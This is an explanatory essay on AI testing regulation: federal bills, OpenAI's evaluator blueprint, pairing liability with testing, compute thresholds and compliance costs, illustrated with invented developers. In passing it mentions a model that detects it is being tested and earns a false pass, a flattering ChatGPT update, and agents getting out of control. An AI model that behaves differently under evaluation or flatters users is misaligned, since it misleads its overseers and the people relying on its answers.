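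The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before staff use them and before public release. This would cover failures like the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened long before any launch. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models became more capable. Hashim and colleagues think the Act is the strongest of the three bills. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months, and by then developers may have released several more generations of models.

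Two other bills take different approaches to timing. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes a bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, that would make developers submit their most powerful systems to the Department of Energy for testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on an AI bill in September 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal to respond after problems arise, by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies.

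### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI used to want a stronger rule than it does now. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recalls that in 2023 the company openly supported licences for powerful frontier models. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a system that stops short of that:

1. Congress would make CAISI permanent and give it money, staff and secure computers.
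2. Once CAISI was ready, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release.
3. CAISI would test the model and its safeguards and recommend fixes.
4. The developer would decide whether to launch, publish the findings and explain how it had responded.
5. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could launch without penalty.

Publishing the findings could give a recommendation some force. If CAISI reported that a model helped novices attack hospitals and Harrow launched it anyway, Harrow would have to explain itself to its customers, and later perhaps to a court. But this works only if CAISI finishes testing before the launch.

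The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues in its critique of the blueprint that the rule binds developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up, because CAISI can't block a launch and a deadline lets developers proceed without it. The institute also notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring some of the risks CAISI would test for, such as loss of control over a model. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop these methods later, with help from the companies whose models it will measure.

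Suppose there are five frontier developers, and each releases a new version every ten weeks, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. That makes 26 launches a year. If CAISI has one team and each evaluation takes six weeks, it can finish about eight a year, and the other 18 models reach the public without a completed evaluation. Three teams could just about keep up if the launches were evenly spaced, but developers often launch within days of each other to avoid falling behind. CAISI would need spare teams for those weeks and would have to pay them during quieter ones too.

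OpenAI's blueprint would reduce the number of evaluations by exempting new versions that differ little from their predecessors. This seems sensible, but it would have exempted the flattering version of ChatGPT, which was a modest update. Congress would have to either accept that some harmful faults would get through or require evaluations for changes so small that minor updates would overwhelm CAISI.

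The alternative is to make developers wait for the evaluator to finish before releasing a model. Anthropic suggested something similar eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic's proposal resembles the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

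If the evaluator is short of staff, the public gets an untested model under OpenAI's plan, whereas under release approval the developer loses sales and its customers wait. Release approval therefore gives rich companies a reason to press Congress for a well-funded CAISI, while under OpenAI's plan an overstretched CAISI wouldn't delay their launches. OpenAI does ask for CAISI to have more money and staff, and to take on new duties only as it becomes able to. But if Congress enacts the deadline without the funding, the company will still be free to launch.

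### The case for making everyone wait

The best argument for a legal requirement is that a developer that delays its release to fix a safety problem can lose customers to rivals that don't wait. In the earlier launch example, a rival's release added $200 million to the large firm's cost of delay, so the large firm launched without the fix. A law that made both firms wait would remove that extra cost, because neither could take the other's customers in the meantime. The large firm would then have a financial reason to fix the problem before launch, which it already knew was right.

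People inside the industry have made a version of this argument. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a July 2026 statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. This is a different request from requiring tests before each launch, but it does show that many of the people who would have to slow down think they need help to do it.

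Another reason to require testing is that a model can harm people who don't use it. Harrow's customers can read its safety report and choose another supplier, but the patients of a hospital that has never used Harrow's model have no such choice. A testing law lets the government check the model on their behalf.

Governments also have knowledge and resources that developers don't. OpenAI's blueprint lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computers for running tests. Suppose a model gives a plausible answer to a question about building a nuclear weapon. Harrow's staff may be unable to tell whether the answer would work because the information they need is secret, but a government expert can check.

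This argument is persuasive for weapons and some kinds of hacking. It is much weaker for other faults, since nobody needs classified knowledge to see that a chatbot is encouraging a teenager to stop eating. It also doesn't automatically favour CAISI, because other agencies hold much of the secret knowledge. OpenAI asks for an order telling those agencies to share people and data with CAISI. Warner's Secure AI Act avoids the need for such sharing by sending models directly to the NSA.

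The NSA has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so it could use a model that finds unknown software flaws as a weapon. A company might reasonably worry that the agency would use the model's weights for more than testing, or that a foreign spy could steal them from the agency.

### Delay, politics and foreign rivals

The simplest argument against compulsory testing is that it makes people wait for something useful. For a developer that releases a new version every ten weeks, a 21-day wait would take up 30% of the time between releases, and a 45-day wait nearly two thirds. The delay would be shorter if the government tested the model while the developer was still running its own tests, and longer if each correction to the model required another wait.

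A badly designed testing rule could delay the fixes that make a launch safer. If Harrow discovers that its model is helping attackers, nobody benefits from keeping the repaired version in a queue for three weeks. The testing rules in the Secure AI Act don't specify when an updated model counts as a new one, though OpenAI's blueprint at least calls for a threshold. A law could also let developers release urgent safety fixes immediately and test them afterwards, but somebody would then have to stop companies from labelling ordinary updates as safety fixes.

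Another objection is that the tests may be weak. A government's test, like a company's, can miss rare faults or give a false pass to a model that detects it is being tested. A false pass from a government may also do more harm, because customers trust an official result and may take fewer precautions. This is a good reason to make the evaluator publish exactly what it tested, but not to leave a dangerous ability untested when experts know how to look for it.

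The shortage of qualified evaluators affects some proposals more than others. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from nothing. But experts who can test a frontier model can also earn a lot by building one. OpenAI wants CAISI to have special hiring rules and competitive pay, and to bring in researchers temporarily. Those researchers would know the subject well, but some would soon return to the companies they had just tested.

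A power to refuse release also invites political misuse. An administration could delay a company that criticised it, approve a friend's model quickly, or demand changes to a chatbot's political answers and call them safety fixes. The administration might not have to refuse anything, since a company with billions of dollars at stake has good reason to please the people making the decision.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act contains some protection against this. The Commerce Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order and tell Congress about any order within three days. A developer could get a hearing and then go to court. The bill would also make these orders the only way anyone in the government, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some of the informal pressure that a purely voluntary system allows.

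The protection has gaps. The Secretary could act without the agreement of the Under Secretary for AI Security, and could issue a provisional order before anyone had prepared a technical assessment. A developer generally couldn't ask a court to review a provisional order until a final order replaced it. A Secretary with a political motive could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the reasons, which may be long enough for a rival to take the developer's customers.

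The last major objection is that American rules might help foreign rivals. The Secure AI Act covers any company that brings a frontier model into US commerce, which formally includes Chinese ones. But the US government can't make a developer in Hangzhou wait before it publishes weights on the internet. If the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, a 21-day wait would use up roughly 6% to 12% of that lead. That delay seems worth accepting to catch a serious danger. An approval that took six months would be much harder to defend, at least for an ability that rivals were about to release anyway.

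A waiting period before release may not slow down research at all, because the company can still use the finished model internally. This weakens the argument about losing to China. That argument is stronger against the SAFE AI Act, which would also require tests before internal use.

### Why testing works better with liability

Whichever power a government chooses, it also has to decide whether a developer that passed the tests should pay for harm the tests failed to predict. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies this with an economic model in which nobody knows beforehand how much an algorithm will harm people other than its users. In its model, neither required testing nor regulatory approval alone produces the best result for society. If tests are cheap, combining required testing with liability comes close to that result, even when developers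 can't pay for all the harm they might cause.

An invented example shows how the combination can work. A developer will earn $200 million from a launch. Its model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $10 billion in harm, of which the developer could pay at most $250 million. A test costs $10 million and always finds the flaw.

| Rule | What pays best for the developer | Its expected profit | Expected harm |
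|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch without testing | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Required test | Test, then launch even if the model is flawed | $190 million | $1 billion |
| Liability | Launch without testing | $175 million | $1 billion |
| Required test and liability | Test, then launch only if the model is sound | $170 million | None |

When the developer is liable for harm but not required to test, it saves money by skipping the test. Launching untested carries a 10% chance of losing $250 million, or $25 million on average. Testing first would cost it $30 million on average, which covers the price of the test and the one launch in ten it would have to cancel. If the law requires the test and the result is bad, the developer knows that launching would mean paying $250 million. It would lose $50 million overall by launching, so it holds the model back without being ordered to.

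The result depends on the quality of the test. If the test finds the flaw only half the time, the developer will launch after every clean result, and the expected harm will fall only to $500 million. The result also depends on how much the developer can pay. A firm that could pay less than $200 million would launch a model it knew to be flawed, because it would earn more from the launch than it could pay in damages. For firms like Tern, required testing and liability may not be enough, and a government would need the power to refuse release.

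A veto would also stop the flawed model in this example. But if the developer is not liable for faults the regulator misses, it has little reason to search for them, even though it usually knows the model far better than the regulator does.

The federal proposals treat liability differently. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, so it comes closest to the combination Guerreiro and his colleagues recommend. OpenAI's blueprint opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harms, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the blueprint states this only as a principle. The July FRONTIER Act would protect the licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. An assessor that carelessly approved a dangerous model could lose its licence but would not have to compensate the victims. Without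 some protection, however, most assessors might refuse the job, because one mistake could bankrupt them.

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models a choice even closer to the one AI developers face. People learn about a risky product through costly experiments before launch, and they keep learning after launch, when they can still withdraw it. The paper compares three ways to control a company: approval before launch, compulsory withdrawal after bad news, and liability for harm.

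Withdrawing a model does little once people have downloaded its weights, so a regulator should demand much stronger evidence before approving an open-weight release. None of the federal proposals with a fixed waiting period makes it longer for open-weight models.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani are more cautious about liability than Guerreiro and his colleagues. They find that liability can discourage products that mostly benefit people other than the company and its customers, and that governments should sometimes remove liability for such products and rely on approval instead. A model that finds and repairs flaws in widely used software might qualify, since it protects millions of people who never pay for it. But it could also help attackers, and the developer would be asking for protection from lawsuits before anyone knew whether defenders or attackers would use it more.

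## Which developers the rules should cover

A government that has chosen a kind of testing rule still has to decide which developers must follow it. Harrow could afford almost any rule, including ones that might bankrupt Tern or Marmot. But Tern's model can help someone break into a hospital, and many teenagers talk to Marmot's app.

California's choice of which developers to cover matters well beyond the state, because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the Governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists this choice among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The state's law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

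### Four places to draw the line

Start-up investors want the rules' coverage to depend on company size. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in many AI companies, argued in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to start-ups. A company of 40 people has no compliance department, so its engineers have to write the reports. Their firm also worried about start-ups that don't train large models themselves, many of which, like Tern, build on open-weight models. If a law made the developers of those models responsible for whatever other people did with them, the developers might stop publishing them.

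The investors' argument about cost is good, but it has little bearing on danger, and they own shares in the companies they want to exempt. California's legislators accepted the argument about cost. In 2025 the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to the bill that became SB 53, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the final law raised the threshold to $500 million.

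Revenue is a poor measure of a laboratory that has investors but no customers. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling anything. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating companies instead of individual models and choosing them by how much they spend on AI research and development, with $1 billion a year as one possible threshold. A company that spends that much can afford to comply. Regulators could also examine things that a single model's test results don't show, such as how well the company guards its weights and what it does with unreleased models. But the rules would not cover a developer that builds something dangerous while spending less than the threshold.

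Most lawmakers have used training compute, alone or together with revenue, to decide which developers to cover. A developer can estimate its compute in advance, so it has time to prepare if the law applies. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 because its compute and revenue thresholds keep its scope clear, though it says the definition of a frontier model could be better.

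The choice of compute threshold strongly affects which developers the rules cover. Suppose a specialised chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. Training with 10²⁵ operations then takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay. Training with 10²⁶ costs about $140 million. In October 2026 David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that would have set the threshold at 10²⁵. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

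California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the best-known argument for considering capability. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53 that covered only very expensive models. In his veto message, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Tern is the kind of developer he described. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also starts at 10²⁶ operations.

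A capability threshold is hard to apply because nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. A small company might have to pay for tests to find out whether the law requires them. This matters less for a company like Tern, which set out to build a tool that finds software flaws and so had reason to expect that capability.

Lawmakers can also decide which developers to cover by how many users a product has. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to social networks and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. China's internet regulator proposed much lower thresholds for humanlike companion chatbots. Its December 2025 draft called for a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

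Reach is a sensible measure for harms that grow with the audience, such as flattery or bad advice to someone in distress. It is useless for Tern, because one attacker among its 2,000 users is enough to cause harm. A new product also has no users on launch day, so a rule based on reach can require a test before launch only if it makes the developer forecast its audience.

### What the laws require before a launch

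| Law | Who has the main duties | What is due by launch | In force | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | A published report on the model | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same | The same | January 2027 | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The same; outside audits are yearly | January 2027, by the state's usual rule for laws passed in spring | $3 million for a repeat violation |
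| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the European Commission designates | Tests, including hostile ones, and steps to reduce risks | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China, Interim Measures of 2023 | Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and registration | August 2023 | Suspension, and fines under other laws |

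In all three American states, a company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer", with many more duties, if it and its affiliates earned over $500 million in the previous year. Because affiliates count, a rich parent company can't avoid the duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day it launches. The law sets no standard for either document. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in September 2025 that developers just have to describe whether and how they assess and reduce these risks. A developer that does little testing could comply by saying so. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold only have to publish a simpler report.

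The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the three state laws differ little. One difference is that New York and Illinois require developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. The federal draft that developed into the FRONTIER Act would have been more lenient toward small firms than any of the state laws, because it exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less from its frontier rules.

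The states disagree most about outside checks. According to CSIS, New York's bill originally required outside evaluations but lost that requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement in July 2025 and then removed it, so a developer there only has to disclose whether it used an outside assessor. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Independent auditors must examine developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). A developer that releases a model every ten weeks will launch about five models between audits.

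The EU Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. Developers above its compute line must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce any "systemic risks" they find. Developers may sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply, and those that sign also send a safety report to the EU's AI Office around the time of launch. The Code lets small and medium-sized firms comply in simpler ways but doesn't exempt them, so a start-up that trains a model above the line must still test it.

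The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using criteria that include its capabilities and number of users. The EU Act is therefore the only one of the five laws that can take compute, capability and reach all into account, although the last two depend on the Commission noticing the model.

In China, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, regardless of its revenue or how much compute it uses. The accompanying technical standard, first issued in 2024, calls for at least 2,000 test questions. In a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. These tests can catch common faults, mostly in answers about politics, discrimination and other sensitive subjects. They do little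 to rule out a rare but severe failure, because a model could pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000. A company that doesn't offer its model to the public doesn't have to run the tests.

The penalties differ more than the duties. A $3 million fine in Illinois would be about 0.04% of Harrow's annual revenue of $8 billion. The EU could fine it $240 million, or 3%.

### The three invented developers under each law

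Suppose all three developers sell their products in all of these places. Harrow used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train its newest model. Tern used 10²² operations to modify an open-weight model that someone else had trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and Marmot did not train any models.

| Law | Harrow (revenue $8 billion, 200 million users) | Tern ($3 million, 2,000 users) | Marmot ($15 million, 30 million users) |
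|---|---|---|---|
| California | Full duties | None | None |
| New York | Full duties | None | None |
| Illinois | Full duties and a yearly audit | None | None |
| EU | Full duties | None for the model | No duty to test the model; must tell users they are talking to an AI |
| China | Assessment and registration | The same, if it sells to the public | Registration, in a lighter form if Harrow's model has already passed |

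The American laws don't cover Tern, even if its base model is above the computing threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that SB 53 counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training, which might seem to make Tern's product a frontier model. But the definition that the California Department of Technology reproduces covers a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and Tern used one ten-thousandth of that amount.

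The EU has a similar rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on the developer's duties only if they use more than a third as much compute as the original training did. To reach that threshold, Tern would need to use over a thousand times more compute than it did.

The state laws leave out both small companies, Tern and Marmot, because a developer has the full duties only if it has both a large model and high revenue. Each additional requirement exempts more companies. If meeting any one test were enough, Tern could qualify through its model's abilities and Marmot through its audience.

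Even Harrow isn't legally required to look for every serious fault. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to the National Law Review. The mental health crises that people had while talking to ChatGPT in 2025 don't fit that definition, because each person was harmed separately. A developer could comply with all three state laws without checking how its model talks to a suicidal teenager.

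California regulates Marmot through a different law, SB 243, which has been in force since January 2026 and applies to companion chatbots whatever the size of the company. Marmot must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows are minors that they are talking to a machine. People it injures by breaking these rules can sue. The law suits Marmot much better than a compute threshold does, but it doesn't require tests before launch.

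Newsom has since moved towards wider coverage. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents got out of control, he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting proposals, released in November, would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature hasn't enacted these recommendations. Their effect on companies like Tern and Marmot would depend almost entirely on how demanding the baseline is.

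### Frontier models below the compute line

A compute threshold can also fail to cover the companies it was written for. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) identified it as the main news in Kaplan's article.

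SB 53 counts post-training, and so does the figure, according to a clarification from Anthropic relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The post also quotes the company as saying that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, guesses that the Mythos and Fable models are among the exceptions and that several Opus models fall below the threshold. Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

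In California, New York and Illinois, a company that has trained even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. If Anthropic has done so, it must publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. But it must publish a report by launch day only for new models that are themselves above that threshold, so it could legally release a Claude model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations without one. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway. A rival that trained equally capable models but kept them all below the threshold would have no duties to the public under these laws.

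The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the same Claude model would be well above it. The EU's total also includes the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data, which SB 53's definition doesn't mention. A developer that trains a student model on a stronger model's answers could therefore have a higher total under the EU rules than under SB 53. Some of the most efficient Claude models might still fall below 10²⁵, in which case the EU rules would cover them only if the Commission designated them. Chinese law doesn't count compute.

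Anthropic isn't the first developer to show the problem. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are the fragments of words in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was the product of training on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's line and a thirtieth of California's. A month later, DeepSeek released a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests.

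Orrick raises the opposite worry, that more companies will cross a fixed line as computing gets cheaper. Both can happen at once. Suppose each year chips become a third cheaper to rent, and developers need only a third as much compute to reach a given level of ability. A model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations this year, well above California's line, would need 10²⁶ next year and about 3 × 10²⁵ the year after, well below it. Over the same two years, the cost of crossing the line would fall from $140 million to about $62 million. The law would then cover more start-ups with ordinary models and fewer of the dangerous models it was meant for.

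California has a procedure for correcting this. The Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's article. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* gives the aim as keeping the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department can only recommend changes, so the legislature would have to pass them.

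The simplest change would be to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ and keep the revenue test. This would bring many of the Claude models back under the rules, but it would not address Tern. It would largely answer Sacks's objection, because start-ups would have to file only the simpler report.

The rules could also measure the model instead of the work that went into it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that developers base shared limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text. Developers can calculate it exactly, and it reflects better methods as well as more chips. But as Kaplan notes, it doesn't depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Tern's dangerous skill comes entirely from post-training, so its product would have the same pretraining loss as the harmless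 model it started from.

### What compliance costs

The most detailed official estimate is for a different part of the EU Act, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants. For its 2021 proposal, the Commission relied on a study that broke each duty into tasks, estimated the hours they would take, and multiplied by a wage. For a system that costs €170,000 to build, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and checking that they were met would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is about 5% to 9% of the cost of building the system.

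A company without a formal quality-management system would also have to create one, which the study estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000. That would be roughly a tenth of Tern's annual revenue and less than 0.01% of Harrow's. An estimate that multiplies hours by wages leaves out the cost of launching late, which may be the largest cost for an AI developer.

These percentages don't apply directly to frontier models, because testing one for dangerous abilities takes scarcer experts and far more computing. A rough calculation with invented figures better shows which developers the cost would burden. If full compliance took five specialists at $400,000 each, a $1 million outside audit, and $1 million of extra testing for each of five launches a year, the total would be $8 million a year.

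| Company | Annual revenue | Cost of full compliance | Cost of a $200,000 basic test and report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow | $8 billion | 0.1% of revenue | 0.0025% |
| A company just over California's line | $500 million | 1.6% | 0.04% |
| Marmot | $15 million | 53% | 1.3% |
| Tern | $3 million | 267% | 6.7% |

$8 million is about 6% of the $140 million cost of training one model with 10²⁶ operations, but 57% of the cost of training one with 10²⁵.

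These figures also overstate the burden on companies that already do the work. CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirror existing industry practice, while stricter bills failed. Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing safety plans and model reports before any state required it. For such companies, the added cost comes mainly from the extra paperwork, the incident reports and, in Illinois, the audit. Companies that had skipped this work would pay much more, but the law is meant to change their behaviour.

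### Whether testing rules protect large firms

The investors fear that large companies will welcome rules that only they can afford. Testing a model costs about the same however many customers use it, so small developers pay the most per customer. Some of them will give up or never start, leaving the large companies with less competition.

Something similar happened after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supplied their technology, such as advertising tools. Within a week of the law taking effect, the websites' use of these suppliers fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The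 overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, though the researchers couldn't be sure that the law's effects had faded too.

The comparison holds only partly, because the GDPR applied to small suppliers as well as large ones, while the American state laws place their heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. Tern pays nothing under these laws, so compliance costs can't drive it out of business. If anything, the laws give it a small advantage over Harrow. They are also unlikely to stop companies from growing, because a business about to cross the revenue threshold would have little reason to turn away customers to save 1.6% of its revenue.

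But the websites dropped suppliers partly because they had to choose whom to trust, and an exemption doesn't help with that. Suppose a bank is choosing between Harrow, which has an auditor's report, and Tern, which has none because no law required it. The bank may well choose Harrow even if Tern's tool is better. Exempting Tern saves it the cost of an audit but leaves it without the evidence a cautious customer wants.

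Rules that delay launches endanger small firms more than rules that require reports. If Tern has $3 million in the bank and spends $500,000 a month, it would spend a quarter of its money during a 45-day wait before launch, while Harrow would go on earning from the models it already sells. The state laws don't impose a wait, since a developer can publish its report on launch day, but several of the federal proposals would.

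The large companies' behaviour is mixed evidence on whether safety rules mainly protect them from competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 in 2024, which is odd if such rules mainly shield them. Anthropic has since supported stricter rules. It may well expect to cope with them better than its rivals would, and it may also believe what it says about the danger. Neither a company's support for a rule nor an investor's opposition settles whether the rule is good.

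The claim that testing rules entrench large firms is plausible for a rule that applies equally to all developers, especially if it imposes a long wait. It is a weak objection to the current state laws, whose more obvious fault is that they require nothing of a small company with a dangerous product.

### Making the rules affordable

Shared tests would remove much of the cost for small developers. The UK's AI Security Institute already gives away Inspect, a set of software tools for testing AI models. If a government also supplied the questions and marking scheme for a dangerous field such as hacking, Tern could run the test in a few days without having to design it. But published questions soon end up in training data, as OpenAI suspected had happened when Astra scored 100% on an old cybersecurity test. The most important questions would therefore have to stay secret, so someone other than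 the developer would have to run the test.

A public testing service could do that. The federal draft that the Future of Privacy Forum analyses would have created government facilities for testing AI systems and a voluntary programme for developers. The EU Act requires member states to set up supervised trial schemes, called regulatory sandboxes, and to give small firms priority. In California, a law that Newsom signed in September 2026 creates a system for certifying independent verification organisations, and another law sets up a register of AI auditors. The California laws would help Tern find a competent assessor but would not pay for one.

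Large developers could pay instead. If a test costs $200,000 and 100 small companies need one each year, the total is $20 million a year. Split among five companies of Harrow's size, that is $4 million each, or 0.05% of Harrow's revenue. Tern would get a free test and a result to show the bank. The service would need enough staff to avoid a queue, because a four-month delay would hurt a company with six months' money even if the test was free.

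Lawmakers could also phase in the duties, each with its own trigger. A company that builds a tool for finding software flaws would run the standard hacking test before launch, however small the company was. The developer of a companion app would run test conversations about self-harm before launch and a fuller assessment when the app reached a million users. Only companies with Harrow's resources would need a complete safety plan and a yearly audit. Tern and Marmot would each pay for one relevant test, and neither would have to write a report on catastrophic risks that its product couldn't cause.

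Phased rules usually include a grace period, so that a company that crosses a threshold has time to hire people and find an auditor. The grace period has to be short for anything that depends on the number of users. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users about two months after launching, and a companion app that grew half as fast could have tens of millions of teenage users before a one-year grace period ended.
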